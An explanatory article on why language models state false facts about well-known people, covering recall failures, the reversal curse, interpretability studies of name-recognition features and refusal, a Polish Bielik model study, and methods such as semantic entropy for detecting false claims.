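| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and for Gemini 3 Pro the figure was 26%. These figures come from the paper's results, but its introduction gives the range of recall failures as 25% to 33%. Google Research's summary, in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), gives 26% to 34%.

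In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma models, the 1-billion-parameter version directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the 27-billion-parameter version recalled 47%. These results suggest that larger models do recall better, although the researchers conclude that they store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures became more common in the larger model mainly because it had stored far more facts that it could fail to recall.

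Gemini 3 Pro stored rare facts almost as often as common ones but recalled them much less often. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. Models may therefore have stored some of the facts they get wrong about little-known athletes. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data.

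### The reversal curse

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for 74%.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this weakness in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model produced the right description 50% of the time when given the name, but it never produced the right name when given the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one from the set. When the training sentences put the description first, accuracy was 96.7% for questions in the same order and 0.1% for questions in the reverse order. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, so varied wording doesn't help if the order is always the same.

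The same pattern seems to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrity-parent pairs, but given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Models can easily reverse a fact that is stated in the prompt.

Training models to predict text from left to right is at least part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

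Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a failure of recall. When the reverse questions were multiple-choice, models did about as well on them as on the direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse ones. This shows that the models had stored a link between the two names, but not that the link works in both directions. A multiple-choice question about the Wolfsburg match would include "Robert Lewandowski" as an option, so a model could go from his name to his record against Wolfsburg, which is the direction it learned. The open question doesn't supply his name, so the model has to find it from the match. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, training in one order seems to have created no usable link in the other.

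### How thinking helps recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two.

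Telling other models to reason step by step was less effective. It made the Gemma models more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it consistently.

Thinking helps models answer these questions even though none of them needs several steps of reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The filler contains no facts, yet accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

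The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the one it was asked for. With thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with thinking turned off when the prompt included that list with the tenth king removed. A model might similarly recall an athlete's title by first listing the athlete's seasons and clubs.

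But the model can also invent facts while thinking. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Difficult questions explain part of this gap, because they lead to more errors in both the thinking and the final answer. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

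### Evidence from inside the model

Calderon and colleagues use only a model's written answers to judge whether it has stored a fact. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity and probabilities have found other signs that models store facts they don't state.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a simple classifier that reads its internal activity. If the classifier ranks answers better than any score based on the probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

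One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It gave the correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", probabilities of 0.01 and almost zero. Pairing each correct answer with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, while the classifier did so in all eight.

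Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A classifier trained on labelled answers found 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on probabilities, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This ranking is indirect evidence that the model stores the fact, because the classifier could have learned to use other signs of a correct answer.

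In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities a model gives to possible first tokens of its answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct opponent is VfL Wolfsburg and the model gives "Hertha" a probability of 0.30, "VfL" 0.25 and "Wolfsburg" 0.20. The two correct beginnings total 0.45, but a program that always picks the most probable token will write "Hertha". Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct beginnings had a total probability of at least 0.2. These made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest chatbot models tested and 47% from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

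These percentages overstate how often a model had the right answer available. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model started with a correct first token and then went wrong, writing, for instance, "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Likewise, a model that gives "VfL" a high probability might be about to name the wrong club, VfL Bochum. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The clearer cases, in which the model picked a wrong first token despite a substantial probability for the correct ones, were only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

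In these clearer cases, the wrong token's probability rose with model size in the Qwen chatbots, from 0.31 to 0.57, but stayed near 0.30 in models without post-training. Post-training seems to make large models put more probability on a single token, whether it is right or wrong.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct first token of the answer. In 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have at least two tokens. But the token is also a hint, since a model given "Wolf" might write "Wolfsburg" because few football clubs begin that way. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had found equally probable. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they had stored some relevant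 knowledge. However, when a program tried different first letters without access to the answer, the models rarely found the right beginning.

### Errors that rewording fixes

A user can't inspect a chatbot's probabilities but can reword the question and ask again. Kim and colleagues classify confident errors this way, calling an error a semantic illusion if any rewording or change of settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if the error persists. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah.

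They recommend about ten rewordings, because further ones changed few of the labels. With ten, 62% of the wrong answers from two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and the remaining 2% expressed doubt. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and answers expressing doubt rose to 32%, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed.

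An error counts as a semantic illusion if just one rewording gets a correct answer, which is a weak standard. With 30 rewordings, the typical question in this group got a correct answer only 13% to 17% of the time, and some of those answers could be lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues require a majority. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an untried rewording might fix an apparent confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

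Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, but they compared average performance on two wordings. The average can stay the same even if a rewording corrects some answers and makes others wrong, so their finding does not necessarily contradict these results.

### How far the conclusion holds

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now recall. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the way they define the two. A model needs to pass only one of two prompts to have encoded a fact, but all four questions to know it. If it passed every prompt with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts and to know 66% of them:

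$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

These figures are close to GPT-5's, although the calculation assumes no difference between storing and recalling. It also treats the results as independent, which they aren't, because a model that passes one wording will usually pass the other. For rare facts, recall fell far more than encoding did, which also counts against this explanation. Still, anyone who asks only direct questions should expect a lower failure rate than the headline figure, since GPT-5 failed at least one direct wording for 17% of the facts it had encoded.

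The article may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues selected details that should be hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed an encoding prompt for only 14% of the facts, so the text doesn't usually reveal the answer. A stronger model can infer more from the text. For the Wolfsburg match, such a model might combine the date with what it has stored about Bayern's fixtures. Testing models on articles about events after their training data ended would show how often they can guess correctly.

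Models are more likely to have stored facts found on Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include it in training and other websites repeat much of it. The figure of 95% to 98% therefore shouldn't be applied to a regional champion's results or a footballer's youth career, which may appear on only one local page.

Under this definition of encoding, a fact would count as encoded even if the model could produce it only by reciting a memorised text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with one biography per person. Calling this a recall failure is misleading if the model never linked the fact to the person's name, because then no question about that person will reliably retrieve it.

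All of these tests also use short answers. A biography written by a model resembles a Wikipedia article, so its earlier sentences might help the model recall the next fact. Recall could be better in biographies than these results suggest, unless an earlier false detail misleads the model.

### What each diagnosis implies for a remedy

A missing fact has to come from outside the model. Search results or a document can supply it for one answer, and developers can add it to the training data or train a larger model that stores more. Rewording the question won't help. Of the methods Kim and colleagues tested, only those that added outside information corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, and they corrected only about 20%.

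When a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, the simplest remedy is to let it think before answering. A user can also restore some of the context in which the fact originally appeared, for example by asking about a particular season or match, or reverse the question by naming the player and asking about the event. "What happened when Lewandowski played Wolfsburg in September 2015?" may work when "Who scored five goals in nine minutes?" fails.

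Developers can also improve recall through training. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, given without visible reasoning. They removed test questions about facts in the training set so the models couldn't learn the answers during training. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. After training, the models often answered as many questions correctly in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before, which suggests that the training mostly made stored facts easier to produce. The training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a difficult test on which the models had started at about 5%.

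Further training can weaken a model's recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialised subject lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Those tests cover other facts, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the lost answers were still stored. But a developer who sees such a drop should test for a recall problem before adding the facts again.

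The full test costs about $500 for a leading model and is mainly useful to developers. Someone who only needs to know whether Lewandowski won a particular title can look it up, which works whether the model is missing the fact or failing to recall it.

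## Why a familiar name leads the model to answer

Football fans can recognise Robert Lewandowski's name without knowing where he was born. Similarly, a language model can recognise a person but be unable to produce a particular fact about them, such as whether they won the World Cup. Recognition here means that the name produces the internal activity typical of people about whom the model has learned facts. Several experiments suggest that recognition strongly affects whether a chatbot answers or declines, so a familiar name can lead it to answer even when it can't produce the fact in question.

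### Finding features that respond to known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. A model's vector at any token mixes many properties together, so its individual numbers reveal little. To separate the properties, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

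$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's vector, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is one of the directions, called a feature, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. The training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed vector. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second, whose weight is $\lambda$, pushes most features to zero. Because only a few features are active at once, many of them turn out to match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

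Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had Gemma complete statements about their attributes. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this is rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail only on the few tested. The model may also get other facts about a "known" player wrong, and this situation produces false details.

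For each feature $j$, they then compared how often it was active at the last token of a name:

$$s_j = f_j(\text{known}) - f_j(\text{unknown})$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of entities for which the feature is active. A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find a feature that works for every type of entity, they scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They found an unknown-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

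The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and to the film title "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men".

### Strengthening and removing the features

To see whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They strengthened a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's vectors at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown entities:

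- Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model decline slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, it invented an answer instead of declining.
- Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced the number of refusals.

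Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to the new behaviour.

The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that carry a person's attributes to the answer gave less weight to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names.

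These interventions were strong, about twice the length of the vectors they changed, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A strong intervention on a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature plays little part in ordinary use, and *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applies this distinction to the same two Gemma features. The removal result is better evidence of ordinary use because it came from taking a signal away rather than adding an unusually large one.

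Asking the model directly whether it recognises someone is less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement for its feed-forward layers out of 30 million features and used it to graph how features strengthen or suppress one another. The replacement copies Haiku imperfectly, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

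One of their examples is Michael Batkin, an invented name. Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graphs suggest how the chat version works:

1. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
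2. The parts of an unfamiliar name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group further.
3. Features related to sport push towards naming one, but for Batkin the push to apologise is stronger.
4. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball".

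When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku's output changed from an apology to a seemingly random sport, such as chess in one case. Weakening the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the weakness of this arrangement. Suppose the push to decline starts at 5, and the model answers if recognition brings it below 2. Recognizing a very famous name might subtract 8, and a moderately familiar one 4. The model answers in both cases, but it may have stored far fewer facts about the second person. The result doesn't depend on whether the model has the fact that the user wants.

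### The paper Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues found a natural error of this kind when they asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write.

For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team. Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper of his. None of the "known answer" features were active, and strengthening them made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of these features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

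Their explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the tendency to decline, and then produced a plausible paper from his field. This is the closest match to the false World Cup title in the Lewandowski example, because both errors credit a familiar person with something famous from their own field. Karpathy has written papers, but the error alone doesn't show whether Haiku had stored any of them.

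The mechanism would also help explain why a false detail can appear in the middle of a good biography. Lindsey and colleagues traced the decision at the first word of the apology. By the second sentence of a biography of Lewandowski, the model has passed that point, and it may never apply the same test to later claims. This is an inference from short answers, since the study didn't trace a long biography.

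Lindsey and colleagues report that they had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, although their account implies that it should. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that an error can arise this way, but it does not show how many errors do.

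### When a strong association supplies the wrong answer

Recognizing a name can prompt the model to answer and also lead it to a wrong detail. The model strongly associates a well-known person with many places, clubs and prizes, and it may give one of these instead of the correct one. For example, it might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he built his career, instead of Honolulu.

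Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to separate wrong answers that draw on the name from guesses that barely use it. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. Like Geva and colleagues, they then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name, and they measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average for correct answers.

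Llama completed 3,506 statements correctly. Of its 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated hallucinations. The mix depended heavily on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-viewed group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most-viewed group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors thus made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed subjects and 29% for the most-viewed. Even for the most-viewed, most errors did not depend strongly on the name by this measure. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, because it is an average calculated from correct answers, and many correct answers also fall below it.

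Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. The vectors at the names were about the same length in both cases, and a similar amount of information passed from the name to the answer. This makes associated errors hard to detect and hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline to answer, using examples of each kind of error. It learned to decline 82% of new questions prone to unassociated errors but only 33% of those prone to associated ones.

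Fame alone doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists in which a wrong candidate competed with the right one. In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. A general bias toward famous names would have produced the opposite result. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% otherwise. The paper attributes the errors to links between a person and a particular institution, award or field. By that explanation, a footballer's strong link to "World Cup" would matter more than the footballer's general fame.

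### The Bielik study

Brzezinka measured recognition and accuracy on the same athletes. The July 2026 study used four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, and three groups of 42 names:

- famous Polish athletes, such as Lewandowski and the ski jumper Adam Małysz;
- real but obscure athletes, for example from lower leagues;
- invented names that sound Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz".

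The prompt asked in Polish who the person was and requested an answer in one sentence. Before the model wrote anything, Brzezinka recorded the activity of the neurons in its feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt. The idea was that a familiar name would concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, its share of the total and the resulting measure of concentration are

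$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The concentration is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. A second measure, the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, captures nearly the same thing but rises as activity spreads out.

The table shows how well the better of the two measures separated famous from invented athletes. The AUROC score is the share of pairs, each with one famous and one invented name, that the measure ranks in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. The other columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described correctly under three standards.

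| Model | Famous vs invented | Strict, all five answers | Soft, all five answers | Soft, at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 | 37 |

A simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors did even better, scoring 0.99 to 1.00. Even with the smallest model's vectors, it could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under the strict standard that model didn't describe any famous athlete correctly in all five answers.

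The activity mostly reflects how familiar a name is and, to a small extent, how it looks. The activity measures separated famous athletes even from obscure real ones, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, so the separation doesn't depend only on odd spellings in the invented names. The scores were only 0.70 to 0.82 between obscure and invented athletes, which makes the activity a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar person exists. Similar results for cities, writers and musicians suggest that the signal isn't specific to sport.

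The activity measures could not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In Brzezinka's example, such a measure can show that a model has never encountered "Roman Lewandowicz", but not that it is about to falsely credit Lewandowski with a world championship.

### What the strict judge also penalised

The strict counts overstate how often the models invented things. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers, with a one-line instruction to say whether each was factually correct. Answers stopped at 64 tokens, and the instruction didn't tell the judge to allow for those cut off mid-sentence. If the program couldn't interpret the judge's reply, it marked the answer as wrong.

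Requiring five correct answers out of five is also strict. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being correct, only 59% of athletes would pass.

Under the softer rubric, an answer had to describe the right person and the right sport. Significant invented achievements still counted as errors, but cut-off sentences and harmless omissions did not. The 11-billion-parameter model passed for 33 of the 42 athletes, compared with 19 under the strict rubric. Many of its failures under the strict rubric may therefore have had little to do with invented titles. The smallest model still made plenty of real errors, passing for only six athletes.

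Brzezinka checked 615 of the softer verdicts by hand and found two anomalies. In one, the softer judge had rejected an answer that credited the sprinter Ewa Swoboda with a European indoor title in 2018. The rejection was arguably right, since no such championships took place that year, and the strict judge had wrongly accepted the answer. But Claude models did all the judging, so any gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect both sets of counts.

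### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

The four models each gave five answers about each of the 126 athletes, or 2,520 in all. Of these, 1,680 were about obscure or invented people. The models declined twice and hedged once. The largest model gave both refusals, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented name.

The request for a single sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, and Brzezinka didn't test Bielik without that request. But given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B, a Google model of similar size to the largest Bielik, declined all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and seven of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not decline consistently for anyone. An internal signal of familiarity is therefore not enough to make a model decline, and Brzezinka attributes the difference between the Bielik and Gemma families to training.

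Even the larger Gemma model described only seven of the 42 famous athletes correctly under the strict standard. For 28 others, it neither declined every time nor gave five answers that the judge accepted. Many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland, so Gemma may have recognised their names without having learned much about them.

### Later evidence for and against the account

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) supports the link between recognition and answering. Changing a direction related to familiarity raised the share of unknown people for whom the model gave a fluent, made-up answer from 27% to 100%. Random changes of the same size garbled the text and never produced a refusal in Polish, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

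*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, an invented name can be detected from internal activity even when using that activity to control the answer fails. Most of its experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, but the finding is a good reason not to treat Bielik's near-perfect scores as evidence that the models use the signal.

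The studies disagree most clearly about whether a model answers or declines by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless recognizing a name suppresses that tendency. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the reverse for Qwen3-1.7B, which tries to answer unless something triggers a refusal. It answered 402 of 784 questions wrongly and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

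The study found a feature for the opening words of a refusal, but none that marked an invented answer. The search covered only one set of features at one layer, so a signal for invented answers could exist elsewhere. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku and declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly. The default behaviour therefore seems to depend on post-training, as the contrast between Bielik and Gemma also suggests.

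The same experiments show that the decision to answer depends little on whether the model has the fact. When the study pushed Qwen's internal state away from refusing, the model gave mostly wrong answers to questions it had previously declined, so refusing had rarely prevented a correct answer. When the study pushed the state towards refusing, almost all of the previously wrong answers began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of them became refusals. The others still gave an answer, so a cautious opening does not guarantee that the model will leave out the false detail.

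### How far this applies to large models

Haiku is the only commercial model in this group whose internal steps researchers traced, and it dates from 2024. Most of the other models have fewer than 12 billion parameters. The distinction between recognising a name and having the fact is well supported, because researchers found it in several model families using different methods. The exact circuit is less certain, and the Qwen results show that it doesn't hold for every chatbot.

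The behaviour of larger models is compatible with the idea that a familiar name leads a model to answer. In the test by Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4 gave no facts at all about some people, but web passages contradicted some of its claims about others. This could happen if the model decided whether to answer based on the name rather than on each fact. It could also happen if the model judged each fact separately but imperfectly, and the scores don't show which explanation is correct.

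Bielik's error counts shouldn't be applied to large models either. Correct descriptions rose steeply between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters, and a much larger model would probably give correct one-sentence descriptions of nearly all these famous athletes. It would also recognise more names. The risk may then shift to moderately known athletes, whose names the model knows well enough to answer but whose titles it has learned only in part. Brzezinka's data can't test this, because the study included only famous and obscure athletes.

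## Finding the false detail before relying on the answer

A familiar name can lead a model to answer whether or not it can produce the fact, so anyone who wants to use the answer has to test its claims one at a time. The following answer about the Polish ski jumper Adam Małysz is constructed:

> Adam Małysz, born in Wisła in 1977, is a former ski jumper. He won the overall World Cup four times and took gold on the large hill at the 2002 Winter Olympics. In 2010 he won two more Olympic medals.

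Five of the answer's six claims are true. The false one is the Olympic gold medal, which Małysz never won. He came second on the large hill in 2002, behind Simon Ammann of Switzerland.

The table lists ways of finding such a claim, roughly in order of the access and effort they need.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question several times | A chat window | Guesses that change from one try to the next | Errors the model repeats every time |
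| Ask about a claim without showing the draft | A chat window | Errors that the model's own earlier text led to | Facts the model never stored, or stored wrongly |
| Compare token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Some claims that the model itself rates as unlikely | Many errors, especially in some languages |
| Read the model's internal activity | The model's vectors and labelled examples | Many invented names and dates | Real names joined in a false claim |
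| Search for each claim | Web search and many model calls, or a person's time | Most errors that a public record contradicts | Errors that the sources share or don't cover |
| Remove claims with low scores | A score for every claim and a set of labelled answers | Enough errors to meet an average target | False claims with high scores |

### Asking again and comparing the answers

A model without a firm answer often gives a different one on each try, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of doubt:

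1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is low if most answers fall into one group and high if they spread over many.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

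$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model gets the question "Which medal did Adam Małysz win on the large hill at the 2002 Winter Olympics?" five times. It answers "Silver", "He won the silver medal", "He came second and took silver", "Bronze" and "He won bronze". The five wordings form two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4:

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five different meanings would give $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Treating each wording as a separate answer would also give 1.61 here, which greatly overstates the model's uncertainty. The measure shows only that the medal needs to be looked up, not which group of answers is right.

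A program with access to token probabilities can weight the groups by the probabilities of their answers instead of counting the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well, so the method can also be used with a closed chatbot.

Tests of the method covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. The average AUROC was 0.79, meaning that the method rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one in 79% of pairs. Entropy calculated from exact wordings scored 0.69, and showing the model several of its own answers and asking whether the main one was true scored 0.70.

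Grouping answers by meaning can wrongly separate answers that match or combine answers that differ. In one example, the grouping program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method flagged a correct and consistent answer as uncertain. Anyone checking sports dates should decide beforehand whether the year is enough.

Checking a whole biography takes extra steps, because one version may describe an athlete's family and another the athlete's titles without the model being uncertain about either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy across the questions for each claim.

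On 150 claims about 21 people, this method separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it takes many model calls. With two questions per claim, checking even the short Małysz text would require 36 extra answers, plus the comparisons of their meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues look for "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with the random draw. Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, confident errors that survive rewording.

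Sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all five answers are "gold", they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be for five correct answers. Sampling can also miss an error that the model makes often but not always. If the model answers "gold" 90% of the time, the probability that five independent answers are all "gold" is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

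*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting self-consistent errors. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 random tries all had the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature 0. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Scores below 0.5 are possible because right answers sometimes vary, so a wrong answer repeated every time looks safer than a typical right one.

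Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues in even larger models, agreement between repeated answers will become a weaker reason to trust an answer, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be self-consistent.

Asking a different model gives a better second opinion than asking the same model again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama wasn't necessarily correct on the other 90%, because it could have made a different error, but a checker could use the disagreement to decide where to look. Two models can still make the same mistake if both learned it from the same popular web page.

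### Asking about a claim apart from the draft

One error in a draft can lead to others. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When the models judged those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

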